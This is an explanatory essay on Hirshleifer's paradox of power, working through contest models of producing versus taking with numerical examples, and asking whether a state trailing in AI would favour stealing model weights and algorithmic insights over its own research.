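# The paradox of power and the theft of AI technology by trailing states

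## What is the paradox of power?

The paradox of power is a result in the economics of conflict about two rivals of unequal wealth, each of which can use its resources to make things or to take what the other has made. The poorer rival tends to put a larger share of its resources into taking, so the gap in wealth between them tends to narrow. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, named the result in 1991. A state whose artificial intelligence (AI) is less capable than a rival's faces a similar choice between spending on its own research and spending on obtaining the rival's technology. Whether Hirshleifer's result applies to such a state depends on exactly what the result claims and on what the state could take.

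The paradox of power, which Hirshleifer described in *The Paradox of Power* (1991), is that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer or larger ones. This is surprising because the winner of one round of a power struggle has more to fight with in the next, so one might expect the strong to become stronger still. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) gives Vietnam as an example of a small nation defeating a larger one. Hirshleifer also had domestic politics in mind, where governments redistribute income from the rich to the poor.

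Hirshleifer reasoned that a poor contender can produce little with its own resources but may gain a lot by fighting for a rich opponent's, so it is rational for it to invest relatively more in the conflict. (A case like Vietnam fits this account but doesn't prove it, since a small country may also win because of its allies or terrain.) In his account, the paradox fails if the conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a modest advantage in effort brings a large advantage in the outcome. The richer side then increases its lead. When conflict is less decisive, he distinguished a strong form of the paradox, in which the two sides end up equal, from a weak form, in which the gap narrows but remains.

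### Producing and taking

*The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer's 2001 collection that reprints the paper, starts from a remark by the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto that people direct their efforts either to producing goods or to appropriating goods that others have produced. Appropriation here means spending resources to take what others have made, or to keep them from taking yours. It need not involve violence or break any law. Hirshleifer included lawsuits, strikes and manoeuvring for promotion ahead of colleagues.

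Suppose Anna and Ben are partners in a small design firm. Anna can work 50 hours a week and Ben can work 30. These hours are their endowments, the resources each starts with and has to divide between client work and haggling over the firm's earnings. An hour of client work adds $100 to a common pot. An hour of haggling adds nothing, but each partner's share of the pot equals his or her share of the total hours spent haggling.

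If neither haggled and both kept their own earnings, Anna would have $5,000 a week and Ben $3,000. But they would not stop there, because with the pot open to dispute, either could take nearly everything by haggling a little while the other did none. They end up haggling for 20 hours each, which leaves a pot of $4,000 that they split equally. Ben can't gain by changing his hours. If he cut his haggling to 10 hours, the pot would grow to $5,000, but his share would fall to a third, about $1,667. If he raised it to 25 hours, he would get a larger share of a smaller pot, about $1,944. The same is true for Anna. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, because each side is doing the best it can given what the other is doing. Neither partner gains by stopping alone, though both would be better off if they could trust each other to stop.

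This kind of analysis came late to economics. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) credit the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo with the first model of the choice between production and appropriation, in 1954, but say it had no discernible impact on the field. Hirshleifer's list of forerunners includes a 1974 paper by Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer about people who steal from one another. Sustained work began only around 1990, led largely by Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman. In a second 1991 article, quoted on UCLA's memorial page *Jack Hirshleifer*, Hirshleifer concluded that conflict can equalize incomes because the poorer side usually has reason to invest more heavily in fighting.

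### How effort becomes an outcome

In the design firm, a partner who did half the haggling got half the pot. That rule is one case of a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' efforts at taking into each side's share of the prize or chance of winning it. The version that economists of conflict use most is the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock had used in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the competition for gains such as political favours:

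p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m)

G1 and G2 are the two sides' efforts (G stands for guns), p1 is side 1's share, and side 2 gets the rest. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the conflict. Garfinkel and Skaperdas call it "effectiveness", and Hirshleifer (1989) calls it the "mass effect parameter" in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*.

When the efforts are equal, each side gets half, whatever m is. If side 1 puts in 2 units and side 2 puts in 1, side 1 gets 59% at m = 0.5, 2/(2 + 1) or 67% at m = 1, and 16/(16 + 1) or 94% at m = 4. A side that makes half its opponent's effort therefore takes 41% of the prize in an indecisive conflict (m = 0.5) but only 6% in a very decisive one (m = 4), which explains Hirshleifer's limit. As m grows without bound, the share of the side with the larger effort approaches 100%. Hirshleifer pointed out that the equations of combat Frederick Lanchester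 published in 1916 amount to this extreme case.

The number p1 can represent either side 1's share of a prize divided between the two sides or its chance of winning the whole prize. A side that is indifferent to risk values the two equally.

Under the ratio form, a side that makes no effort loses everything if its opponent makes any effort, so neither peace nor surrender can be an equilibrium in this model. Hirshleifer thought this a crucial flaw, since both happen. He proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts, and a side that does not fight keeps something. He thought the ratio form suits a fight on open ground with full information, while the difference form suits conflicts with refuges and imperfect information. It is also hard to determine m for any real conflict. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, writing in 2006, knew of no empirical estimates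 of these functions.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The poor do better out of conflict" has three possible meanings, and one can be true without the others. It can mean that the poorer side spends a larger share of its resources on taking, that it gains relative to the richer side, or that it ends up with more than it would have had otherwise.

In the design firm, Ben and Anna each haggle for 20 hours. That is 67% of Ben's 30 hours and 40% of Anna's 50, so Ben devotes the larger share of his resources to taking. He also gains relative to Anna, because he gets 50% of their joint income instead of the 38% he would have had if each had kept their own earnings. But he is worse off in absolute terms. He takes home $2,000 instead of $3,000, and has caught up with Anna only because she has lost more than he has.

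The poorer side can end up with more than it could have produced alone if the gap in endowments is wide enough relative to the decisiveness of the contest, m. The payoffs that Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive imply that, for m up to 1, this happens only if the richer side starts with more than 2m + 1 times as much as the poorer side. That is more than three times as much at m = 1 and more than twice as much at m = 0.5. If Anna had 60 hours, Ben had 20 and m were 0.5, each would haggle for about 13 hours and take home about $2,667, which is more than the $2,000 Ben could have earned from his own work with clients.

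The result also depends on whose property is at stake. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of university lecture notes, describes two nations fighting over a resource that neither owns. If they are equally good at fighting and m is 1, each spends a quarter of the resource's value on the war and expects a net gain of a quarter. This holds however much richer one nation is, as long as the poorer one can afford its quarter. Here the poorer nation does gain absolutely, because it is not helping to destroy output that it would otherwise have shared.

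Spending a larger share of one's time on taking also doesn't guarantee a relative gain. If Anna still has 60 hours and Ben 20, but m rises to 4, Ben haggles for all 20 of his hours and Anna for about 28 of her 60. Yet Anna gets about 79% of their income, up from the 75% she would have had without any haggling.

Business partners presumably care about how much they end up with in absolute terms. Rival states may care more about their relative position, and a government that does might accept a loss if its opponent lost more.

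### What a trailing state can take

The leader is the state with the most capable AI, and trailing states have less capable AI. Part of the leader's advantage is information, which others can copy.

The most complete thing a thief could take is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing them takes a great deal of computation, but they are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A developer cannot learn how to build a better model from the weights alone. That requires algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that let a developer get more capability from the same computing power. Some of these insights are in code and documents that a spy could steal. Engineers carry others in their heads and pass them on when they change jobs or talk to friends.

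A trailing state may also acquire capabilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This requires access only to the other model's answers, not to its weights or the methods used to build it. The new model gains some of the original's abilities but is not a copy of it. Distillation is lawful in many uses, such as when a company distils its own large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. It is disputed when a developer does it against the terms of the company that provides the original model.

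The rest of the leader's advantage consists of chips, power supply and staff, which nobody can copy. A trailing state can buy or smuggle chips and hire engineers away, but it has to obtain each one separately, and it has to build power stations. It also gets little use from copied weights without the chips and electricity to run them, or from a description of a training method without people who can apply it.

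Copying fits the economists' model badly in one respect. Every dollar that Ben wins by haggling is a dollar that Anna does not get. But when a spy copies a file of weights, the leader still has the file and its AI is as capable as before, though its lead has shrunk. In the contest success function, p1 is best read as a probability for the theft of weights, which mostly either succeeds or fails. For algorithmic insights, which can arrive piece by piece, p1 is closer to a share.

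A trailing state can divide its money and skilled people between research and espionage. Hirshleifer's reasoning suggests that the poorer side should lean towards taking, which here means espionage. Does this still hold when the leader also keeps whatever the state steals, and the state must find its own chips and electricity to use it?

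## Why does the poorer side put a larger share of its resources into taking?

In the design firm, Anna and Ben each spent 20 hours haggling, although Anna had 50 hours a week and Ben had 30. In the basic model, two sides that are equally good at producing and at taking put the same amount of resources into taking, however unequal their totals, as long as the poorer side has that much. That amount is a larger share of the poorer side's resources. A state that trails in AI may not meet the model's assumptions, so the role of each assumption matters.

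### The model

The version that Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out has two sides with resources R1 and R2, where R1 is the larger. Each side spends an amount G on taking and puts the rest into production, where one unit of resources makes one unit of output. Everything that the two sides make goes into a single pool of size

Y = R1 + R2 − G1 − G2

and the payoff of side i is its share of that pool:

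Vi = pi × (R1 + R2 − G1 − G2)

The share pi comes from the ratio form of the contest success function, with decisiveness m. Each side chooses the G that maximizes its own payoff, given the other side's choice. Both sides are risk-neutral, and a unit of effort is equally effective whichever side uses it.

Hirshleifer used a more general formula for output, with a parameter for how much each side's work complements the other's, as it does between close trading partners. The derivation here assumes the lowest value of that parameter, which makes output a plain sum.

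Few rivals literally pool all their output. Garfinkel and Skaperdas offer another reading of the same equations, in which pi is both the fraction of its own output that side i protects and the fraction of its rival's output that it seizes. G then includes the resources used for guarding as well as for stealing.

The two sides may also agree to divide the output in the proportions p1 and p2 instead of fighting, each knowing what a fight would bring. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that such an agreement leaves spending on G unchanged, even if a fight would destroy part of the output. If a fight would destroy a quarter of it, for example, each unit of G would win a quarter less, but the output given up to produce that unit would also have been worth a quarter less, so the best choice of G stays the same. Settling saves the quarter that a fight would have destroyed, but not the resources that both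 sides put into G.

### What one more unit of taking is worth

When a side moves one more unit from production to taking, its share of the pool rises and the pool shrinks by one unit. The side bears only part of that shrinkage. If it is getting 30% of the pool, it loses 0.3 of the missing unit and its rival loses the other 0.7. It should therefore keep moving resources into taking until

(rise in its share from one more unit) × (size of the pool) = (its share)

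Economists call this a first-order condition. The left side is the gain from the last unit of taking, and the right side is what is given up for it. At the best choice, the two are equal.

Suppose R1 = 100, R2 = 60 and m = 1, the value of m that Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) use for most of their analysis in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*. If both sides start by putting half of their resources into taking, the richer side puts in 50 and the poorer side 30. The pool is 80, and the richer side gets 62.5% of it.

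One more unit of taking would raise the poorer side's share by about 0.8 percentage points. It would gain a little over 0.6 of a unit and give up a little under 0.4, so it should take more. For the richer side, one more unit would raise its share by only about 0.5 percentage points. It would gain a little under 0.4 of a unit and give up a little over 0.6, so it should take less and produce more.

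If both sides start by putting the same share of their resources into taking, the poorer side has two reasons to put in more. It puts in less in absolute terms, so an extra unit from it changes the balance of effort more than an extra unit from the richer side would. It also gets a smaller part of the pooled output, so it loses less when a unit moves from production to taking.

These pressures disappear only when the two sides spend the same amount. Under the ratio form, one more unit of effort raises side 1's share by m × p1 × p2 / G1. With this in the first-order condition, p1 cancels out, and the same steps work for side 2:

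G1 = m × p2 × Y

G2 = m × p1 × Y

Each side's best effort is therefore proportional to the share that its rival gets. Dividing the first equation by the second gives G1/G2 = p2/p1. If side 1 spent more than side 2, the left side of this equation would be greater than 1. But side 1 would then also have the larger share, which would make the right side less than 1. Both can hold only if G1 = G2, and then each side gets half of the pool. Putting p1 = p2 = 1/2 back into the equations gives

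G1 = G2 = [m/(m+1)] × (R1 + R2)/2

V1 = V2 = [1/(m+1)] × (R1 + R2)/2

(These are maximums and not minimums. As G1 rises, both p2 and Y fall, so the first equation can hold at only one value of G1, and up to that value more taking pays.)

The solution depends on the two sides' resources only through their average, (R1 + R2)/2, so how those resources are divided makes no difference within the range where the solution applies. If side 2 lost ten units to side 1 before the contest began, neither side's effort or payoff would change.

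The fraction of all resources that goes into taking is m/(m+1), which is a third at m = 0.5 and a half at m = 1. The half comes from a model with no police or courts and is not an estimate for a real economy. But Skaperdas and Vaidya argue, from separate evidence, that the actual costs of conflict far exceed the usual estimates of the costs of distortions from taxes and trade protection.

### When the poorer side can and cannot match the richer

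The solution requires the poorer side to have enough resources to pay for G and still produce something. Economists call this an interior solution, meaning an equilibrium in which each side both produces and takes. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the condition for it:

R2 > [m/(m+2)] × R1

The poorer side needs more than a third as many resources as the richer side when m = 1, and more than a fifth as many when m = 0.5.

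Resources of 100 and 60, which are Anna and Ben's hours doubled, meet the condition at m = 1. The average is 80, so each side spends 40 on taking. That is 40% of the richer side's resources and 67% of the poorer side's. The pool is 80 and each side ends up with 40, which is the strong form of the paradox.

On the second reading of the model, the richer side produces 60 units, protects 30 and loses 30 to theft. The poorer side produces 20, protects 10 and loses 10. Each side steals from the other, but the richer side has more to steal, so the poorer side gains a net 20 units.

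The poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into taking as the gap in wealth widens. At m = 1, two equal sides each put in half. If one side is twice as rich as the other, the poorer side puts in 75% and the richer side 37.5%. If it is three times as rich, the poorer side puts in everything and the richer side a third.

Beyond that point, the poorer side can no longer match the amount its rival puts into taking. With resources of 100 and 20, each side would put in 30 under the formula. The poorer side has only 20, so it puts all of it into taking and produces nothing. This is a corner solution, an equilibrium in which at least one side puts everything into one activity.

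The richer side's best reply follows from its own first-order condition. *War Over an Internal Prize. Conditions for Peace*, a set of university lecture notes, gives a formula that at m = 1 reduces to

G1 = √(R2 × (R1 + R2)) − R2

If the two sides start with 100 and 20, the richer side puts √2,400 − 20, or about 29, into taking, and the poorer side puts in all 20. That leaves a pool of about 71, of which the richer side gets 59%, or about 42, and the poorer side gets about 29. The richer side started with five times as much as the poorer side and finishes with about 1.4 times as much, which is the weak form of the paradox.

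The richer side keeps more by spending about 29 of its 100 units on the contest, and putting up with more theft, than by overwhelming a rival that has only 20 units to spend. If it spent 60, it would win three quarters of the pool. But the poorer side produces nothing, so the pool holds only the richer side's own output, and spending 60 would shrink it to 40 units. The richer side would then keep 30 units, compared with 42 if it spent about 29.

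### Gaining on a rival without getting richer

For comparison, if property were secure, each side would keep whatever it made and spend nothing on taking. The two sides would then end up with 100 and 60 in the first example and 100 and 20 in the second.

In the first example, conflict closes the gap completely, but both sides lose, as in the design firm. The poorer side falls from 60 to 40 and the richer side from 100 to 40. In the second example, the poorer side gains, rising from 20 to 29, but it still ends up behind the richer side, which falls from 100 to 42.

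The threshold for an absolute gain, which the account of the design firm gave without proof, follows from the payoff formula. At an interior solution the poorer side gains if its payoff is greater than its original resources:

(R1 + R2) / (2(m+1)) > R2

Multiplying out gives R1 > (2m+1) × R2.

But an interior solution requires R1 to be less than (1 + 2/m) × R2. At m = 1, this limit and the threshold for a gain are both three times R2. The poorer side therefore cannot both draw level and end up with more than it could have produced alone, because the range in which it gains starts where the range in which it draws level ends. The two ranges overlap only if m is below 1. At m = 0.5, the poorer side does both if its rival is between two and five times as rich, as in the example where Anna had 60 hours and Ben had 20.

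A less decisive contest also reduces the poorer side's loss in cases where it ends up worse off. With resources of 100 and 60 and m = 0.5, each side spends about 27 and ends up with about 53. The poorer side closes the gap and loses about 7 units instead of 20.

The same threshold determines whether a poor nation would choose war. *War Over an Internal Prize* examines a 2010 model by the economists Carmen Beviá and Luis Corchón, in which two nations can keep what they have or fight for everything. The winner recovers part of what both nations spent on the war. If that part is close to zero, the payoffs from war are those of the m = 1 model above. The richer nation always prefers peace, and the poorer nation prefers war only if its rival is more than three times as rich.

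If the winner can recover only half of the spending, the threshold rises to 3.5 times, because the richer nation spends less on the war when it can recover less of the money. This gives the poorer nation a better chance of winning, which makes war more attractive to it despite the greater waste.

The richer nation can remove the poorer nation's incentive to start a war by giving it some wealth. If the richer nation has 100 and the poorer has 20, a gift of 10 leaves them with 90 and 30. At that ratio of exactly three to one, the poorer nation no longer gains from a war, and the richer nation keeps 90 instead of the 42 it would expect to have after one. Such a gift is one way the paradox could lead to the redistribution that Hirshleifer had in mind. It works only if neither nation arms before war is declared. Otherwise the poorer nation would have reason to accept the gift and then arm against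 an unarmed rival.

All these payoffs are based on the assumption that each side cares only about how much it ends up with, which may not be true of rival states. Hirshleifer observed that a runner can win a race by running faster or by tripping the opponent. Similarly, a state that only wants to be ahead would find hindering its rival as useful as improving its own position.

Suppose each side cares only about the difference between its own payoff and its rival's. The poorer side then has an extra reason to stop producing, because a smaller pool means a smaller gap. With resources of 100 and 60 and m = 1, the poorer side spends all 60 units on taking and the richer side spends about 79. This leaves a pool of about 21 units, of which the richer side gets 12 and the poorer 9. A concern for relative position therefore strengthens the poorer side's tendency towards taking, but in this example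 both sides end up with a small fraction of their original resources, and the poorer side is still behind.

### Less productive instead of poorer

So far the two sides have differed only in how much they start with. They may also differ in what they can make from it. Let β be the output that a side gets from each unit of resources it puts into production. The size of the pool is then

Y = β1 × (R1 − G1) + β2 × (R2 − G2)

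A unit that side 1 moves into taking now costs β1 units of output instead of one. The first-order conditions become β1 × G1 = m × p2 × Y and β2 × G2 = m × p1 × Y, and dividing one by the other gives Garfinkel and Skaperdas's result:

G2/G1 = (β1/β2)^(1/(m+1))

The less productive side spends more on taking, so it gets more than half of the pool. If side 1 makes 4 units of output from each unit of resources, side 2 makes 1, and m = 1, then the ratio of side 2's spending on taking to side 1's, G2/G1, is the square root of 4. Side 2 therefore spends twice as much as side 1 and gets two thirds of the pool.

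Skaperdas's *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus* explains this with the example of Robinson, who catches fish, and Xena, who gathers coconuts. Each can also spend time on weapons. If an hour of fishing adds more to their joint welfare than an hour of gathering, they lose more when Robinson spends an hour on weapons than when Xena does. Xena therefore has a comparative advantage in grabbing, even if she fights no better than Robinson, because she gives up less by leaving her other work. If property were secure, the more productive of the two would be better off. Skaperdas and Vaidya's recent restatement also concludes that when property is insecure, a person's reward can easily fall as their productivity rises.

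Skaperdas finds historical support in the knights, lords and other specialists in violence who lived better than the peasants who fed them. This fits the model but is loose evidence, because a lord's advantage may have come from inherited land or control of the courts as much as from a lack of more productive work.

In the additive model, a less productive side can overtake its rival, while a side that is merely poorer can at best draw level. Suppose both sides have 100 units of resources, with β of 4 and 1 as before. If property were secure, they would produce 400 and 100 units of output. In the conflict, the more productive side spends about 42 units of resources on taking and the less productive side spends about 83. The more productive side ends up with about 83 units of output and the less productive side with about 167.

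This considerably weakens the incentive to improve. If both sides in this example had a β of 1, each would end up with 50 units. When side 1 raises its β to 4, the pool grows by 150 units, but side 1 gets only 33 of them and its rival gets 117. Side 1 still gains here, but Skaperdas cites work by Gonzalez (2001) in which a side may turn down a better technology, even a free one, because adopting it would put the side at a strategic disadvantage. He offers the water mill as a possible case, since Romans knew of it by the first century AD but Europeans didn't generally adopt it until the eleventh.

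If both sides become more productive in the same proportion, they divide their resources and the pool as before, because only the ratio of β1 to β2 enters the formula.

### The two differences can pull in opposite directions

A side can be poorer without being less productive, and vice versa. The table gives three examples at m = 1. In each, the "leading" side is the one that would make more if both sides only produced.

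| | Resources (leading, trailing) | Output per unit (leading, trailing) | Part of resources spent on taking (leading, trailing) | Trailing side's share under secure property | Trailing side's share under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources, less productive | 100, 100 | 4, 1 | 42%, 83% | 20% | 67% |
| More resources, less productive | 100, 200 | 4, 1 | 50%, 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Fewer resources, more productive | 100, 40 | 1, 2 | 37%, 66% | 44% | 41% |

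In the second row, the trailing side has twice the resources of the leading side and is a quarter as productive. It still wins two thirds of the pool, but each side now devotes half of its resources to taking. Hirshleifer's prediction that the poorer side devotes a larger share applies to a side with fewer resources, so it need not hold for a large, inefficient rival.

In the third row, the trailing side is small and efficient. It devotes a much larger share of its resources to taking than its rival does, as the paradox predicts, yet it falls further behind. Each unit it diverts reduces its output by two units, so it diverts fewer units than its rival and gets the smaller part of the pool. Insecure property is a greater threat to a small, efficient side than to a large, inefficient one.

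In this model, the distribution of resources doesn't affect how the sides divide the pool, as long as both produce something. Garfinkel and Skaperdas attribute this to two assumptions, that the sides are indifferent to risk and that their outputs simply add up. If either assumption fails, the side with more resources tends to get more of the pool. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1997), in *The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities*, found this in a more general model, where a larger endowment increases a side's share of income but various improvements in its productivity reduce it.

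The productivity result is the more robust of the two. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that it holds for a broad class of contest success functions and for more general kinds of production, whereas the exact equality in the strong form depends on output being a plain sum.

A state can trail in AI because it is poorer, with fewer chips, less electricity and a smaller research budget. It can also trail because it is less productive, building a less capable model with the same chips and number of engineers because it lacks the leader's algorithmic insights. Export controls might leave a state with excellent engineers short of chips, while a wealthy state that has only recently started might have plenty of chips but few people who know how to use them.

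A state with few chips has reason to put resources into taking because it has little compared with what the leader could lose, while an inexperienced state has reason to do so because its own research would have achieved little with the same money and people. This second argument depends on the assumption that an inexperienced state is no worse at espionage than its rival. But someone has to recognise which files are worth stealing and understand them afterwards, and an engineer who can do that would probably have been useful in the state's own laboratories.

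## When does the richer side pull further ahead instead?

The richer side pulls further ahead if it ends up with a larger share of the two sides' combined wealth than it had at the start. This may happen when the trailing state relies on unskilled spies, but it can also happen when the two sides are equally skilled.

### Decisive contests between very unequal sides

In Hirshleifer's account, the richer side pulls further ahead only if conflict is decisive enough. The basic model shows how decisive it must be, again for two sides that have 100 and 20 units of resources and fight over everything they produce.

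| Decisiveness (m) | Spent on taking (richer, poorer) | Payoffs (richer, poorer) | Ratio of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29, 20 | 42, 29 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 34, 20 | 49, 17 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 34, 20 | 55, 11 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 33, 20 | 59, 8 | 7.2 |

The richer side started with five times as much as the poorer side, so it pulls further ahead only if it ends with more than five times as much. This happens once m is slightly above 3. Neither side's spending on taking changes much as m rises from 1 to 4, and the poorer side can't increase its spending because it already puts everything into taking at m = 1. At m = 4, the richer side spends about 1.64 times as much as its rival and ends with about 7.2 times as much (1.64 to the fourth power).

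The poorer side still devotes a larger share of its resources to taking (all of them, compared with a third for the richer side), but it falls further behind. It has no better choice as long as its own output is also open to seizure. If it moved 5 of its 20 units back into production, its payoff would fall from about 8 to about 3. The richer side also loses, falling from 100 to 59.

High decisiveness alone does not put the richer side further ahead. With resources of 100 and 80 and m = 4, each side spends 72 on taking, which leaves a pool of 36 that they split equally. The contest is ruinous for both, but they end up equal because the poorer side has enough resources to match its rival's spending on taking. At m = 4, it can do this only if the richer side has less than 1.5 times its resources, whereas at m = 1 the limit is three times. Greater decisiveness therefore makes it harder for the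 poorer side to keep up and increases its loss if it falls short.

Extreme inequality can favour the poorer side. If the two sides have 2,000 and 20 units and m = 3, the richer side wins nearly 99% of the pool. The poorer side still gets about 27 units, more than it started with, and the richer side goes from having 100 times as much as the poorer side to about 69 times as much. The richer side could reduce the theft further, but the extra guarding would use more resources than it saved.

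The exact condition follows from the richer side's first-order condition. Let the poorer side have 1 unit, all of which it puts into taking, and let the richer side have r units. The lead grows only if

[m × r / (1 + r + m)]^m > r

At m = 3 the left side never exceeds r, and it equals r only when r is 8. So in this model the richer side cannot pull further ahead at any m below 3, however rich it is. The threshold of 3 depends on the assumption that total output is the sum of the two sides' outputs.

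Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that economists often assume m is at most 1 for technical reasons, which leaves this case out of much of the literature. They also describe a derivation by Jia (2005) that gives m a concrete meaning. Suppose each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the side that performs better wins. With a suitable distribution of the random factor, this produces the ratio form, and m is higher, and the contest more decisive, when there is less randomness.

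This suggests how to judge whether m is low or high for the theft of AI technology, even without an estimate. If a spy can succeed because one employee out of thousands opens the wrong attachment, luck matters a lot and m is low. If a theft requires months of undetected work inside a closely watched network, the richer side probably wins more reliably, which would mean m is higher.

A high m can also end the contest. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, concluded that rivals can keep holding and seizing resources without a higher authority only if m is low enough and their incomes stay above the minimum they need to survive. If that minimum were 10 units, the poorer side in the m = 4 example would not survive, even though it started with 20.

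### A prize larger than both budgets

When the two sides fight over their own output, the richer side holds back because its spending on the fight shrinks a prize that it mostly produces itself. It no longer has this reason to hold back when the prize comes from outside.

The contest over an unowned resource in *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, which follows a model by the economists Charles Anderton and John Carter, is of this kind. If the resource is worth b, the net gain of side 1 at m = 1, with equal skill, is

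V1 = b × G1/(G1 + G2) − G1

and side 2's is the same with the labels exchanged. Each side keeps whatever it does not spend, and can't spend more than it has. With budgets of 100 and 20, the result depends on the size of the prize.

| Prize | Spent (richer, poorer) | Net gain (richer, poorer) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| 200 | 43, 20 | 94, 43 |
| 1,000 | 100, 20 | 733, 147 |

When the prize is 80, each side wants to spend a quarter of it, which the poorer side can just afford, and the two gain equally. When the prize is 200, the poorer side runs out of money and gains less than the richer side. When it is 1,000, both sides spend everything they have. Each unit spent then wins 1/120 of the prize, so the gains are proportional to the budgets, an outcome the notes call "scarcely paradoxical".

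According to the notes, this last case occurs when each side's budget is less than a quarter of the prize. That condition is exact if the budgets are equal. If they are unequal, the prize has to be larger, because the richer side does not need to spend everything against a rival that can spend very little. The threshold is (R1 + R2)²/R2, which is 720 for budgets of R1 = 100 and R2 = 20.

The poorer side normally makes up for having less money by being willing to use a larger share of it. When the prize is worth many times what either side has, both are willing to use all their money, so they differ only in how much they have.

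At m = 1 the richer side's lead stays at five to one, although the absolute gap grows from 80 to about 667. Above m = 1 it can pull further ahead. At m = 2, with the same prize of 1,000, it spends about 90 and wins about 95% of the prize, roughly 20 times as much as its rival. Pulling further ahead is much easier with a very large outside prize than in the contest over the sides' own output, where the richer side could not do so until m was above 3.

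If governments regard leadership in AI as worth almost any sum, the outside-prize model seems to apply. A poorer state could then no longer make up for having less by trying harder than its rival, because the rival would already be trying as hard as it could.

That conclusion depends on what limits each side's effort. No government spends its whole national income on AI, so the budget in the model corresponds to the money, chips and skilled people that a state can bring to the contest. A state that commits 10% of its income outspends one three times as rich that commits 3%. A poorer state could therefore benefit if its government acted on a belief that leadership is priceless and its rival's government did not.

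Part of the value of AI leadership also lies in systems that the two states build themselves, so it is not entirely an outside prize. Moving researchers into intelligence work would delay those systems. Effort in this model is anything that improves a side's chance of winning, whether research or espionage. The model can therefore justify spending heavily on the race, but it doesn't show whether the money should go to research or to espionage.

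### Complementary work and aversion to risk

The equal division at m = 1 also depends on outputs that simply add up. Suppose instead that the two sides' work is complementary, so that each side's contribution is worth more when there is plenty of the other's. Hirshleifer's general formula for output is

Y = (E1^(1/s) + E2^(1/s))^s

where E1 and E2 are the resources each side puts into production and s measures how complementary they are. (A constant that only scales output is left out.) At s = 1 this is the plain sum.

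With resources of 100 and 60, m = 1 and s = 2, the richer side spends about 43 on taking and the poorer about 35. The richer side gets about 55% of the output, whereas with s = 1 it would get half. With s = 2, the poorer side's productive work is the scarcer input, so at the solution one more unit of it would add about one and a half times as much output as one more unit of the richer side's. The richer side therefore gives up less output for each unit it moves from production to taking.

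This weakens the paradox without reversing it. The richer side started with 62.5% of the resources, so even with complementary production it loses ground.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas say that risk aversion also makes effort depend on endowments again, provided each side has something outside the contest. If everything is at stake and the loser gets nothing, both sides face the same gamble whatever they started with, so two equally risk-averse sides will choose the same effort.

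Suppose two sides have budgets of 100 and 20, keep what they don't spend, and compete for an outside prize of 40 at m = 1. If neither side minds risk, each spends 10 and has an even chance of winning. Now suppose each side judges gains and losses as percentages of its wealth, a common way to represent caution (formally, each maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth). The richer side then spends about 9.7 and the poorer about 6.3, so the richer side wins about 61% of the time.

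A failed attempt costs the richer side about a tenth of its wealth and the poorer side about a third. The poorer side still devotes a larger share of its resources to the contest and, on average, narrows the gap. But it now holds back because it is poorer, which it did not do when the sides were indifferent to risk.

If a rival catches a state trying to steal its technology, that state may also lose much more than the money it spent, such as access to chips, markets or scientific exchanges. If a poor state depends on these more than a rich one does, fear of exposure would reduce its effort further. The opposite is possible for a state that already faces sanctions and has little left to lose.

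### Unequal skill at taking

In the basic model, equal efforts always bring equal shares. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a simple way to relax this, by adding a number φ between 0 and 1:

p1 = φ × G1^m / (φ × G1^m + (1 − φ) × G2^m)

When both sides make equal efforts, side 1 gets a share equal to φ. φ can represent better training, better equipment or a strong defensive position. The defender usually has the advantage, though not always.

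Suppose that the sides have 100 and 60 units, that m = 1, and that equal efforts would give the richer side 80% of the pool. The richer side then devotes about 27 units to taking and the poorer side about 53. That leaves a pool of 80, and the richer side gets about 53 of it and the poorer side about 27. The richer side started with 1.67 times as much as its rival and finishes with twice as much.

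The more skilled side puts in less effort because it receives most of the pool, and so bears most of the loss when it takes a unit out of production. The poorer side's extra effort offsets part of the skill gap, so the richer side needs more than a small advantage in skill to pull further ahead. In this example, it would have to receive more than about 74% of the pool if both sides made equal efforts. If it would receive only 60% at equal efforts, it would end up with about 55%, less than the 62.5% it started with.

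If the poorer side had the same advantage, it would end up with twice as much as the richer side. Differences in wealth and in skill at taking therefore have to be assessed separately. *Contest Models of War* points out that its basic result doesn't depend on wealth, partly because the model assumes that a much poorer nation can be much better at fighting. If wealth buys better equipment and training, the richer side will tend to have the advantage in skill.

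For AI, the relevant skills are guarding the leader's technology and obtaining it. A side's position in AI does not by itself determine how skilled it is. A trailing state with weak laboratories may have a strong intelligence service, because intelligence services have other work and may have existed long before modern AI. A company that leads in AI research may also be careless about security.

### When the difference in effort matters

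The difference form that Hirshleifer proposed as an alternative to the ratio form is

p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (G2 − G1)))

Here k sets how decisive a lead in effort is, as m does in the ratio form. At k = 0.04, a lead of 10 units gives the leading side about a 60% chance of winning, whether the efforts are 20 and 10 or 210 and 200. Under the ratio form with m = 1, that chance would be 67% in the first case and 51% in the second.

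Hirshleifer had military reasons for this proposal. A force gains a great deal by growing from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger, so extra troops should help most when the two forces are about equal. The difference form has that property, unlike the ratio form. He cites T. N. Dupuy's study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which the turning point was close to equality. That evidence comes from battles, and espionage may work differently.

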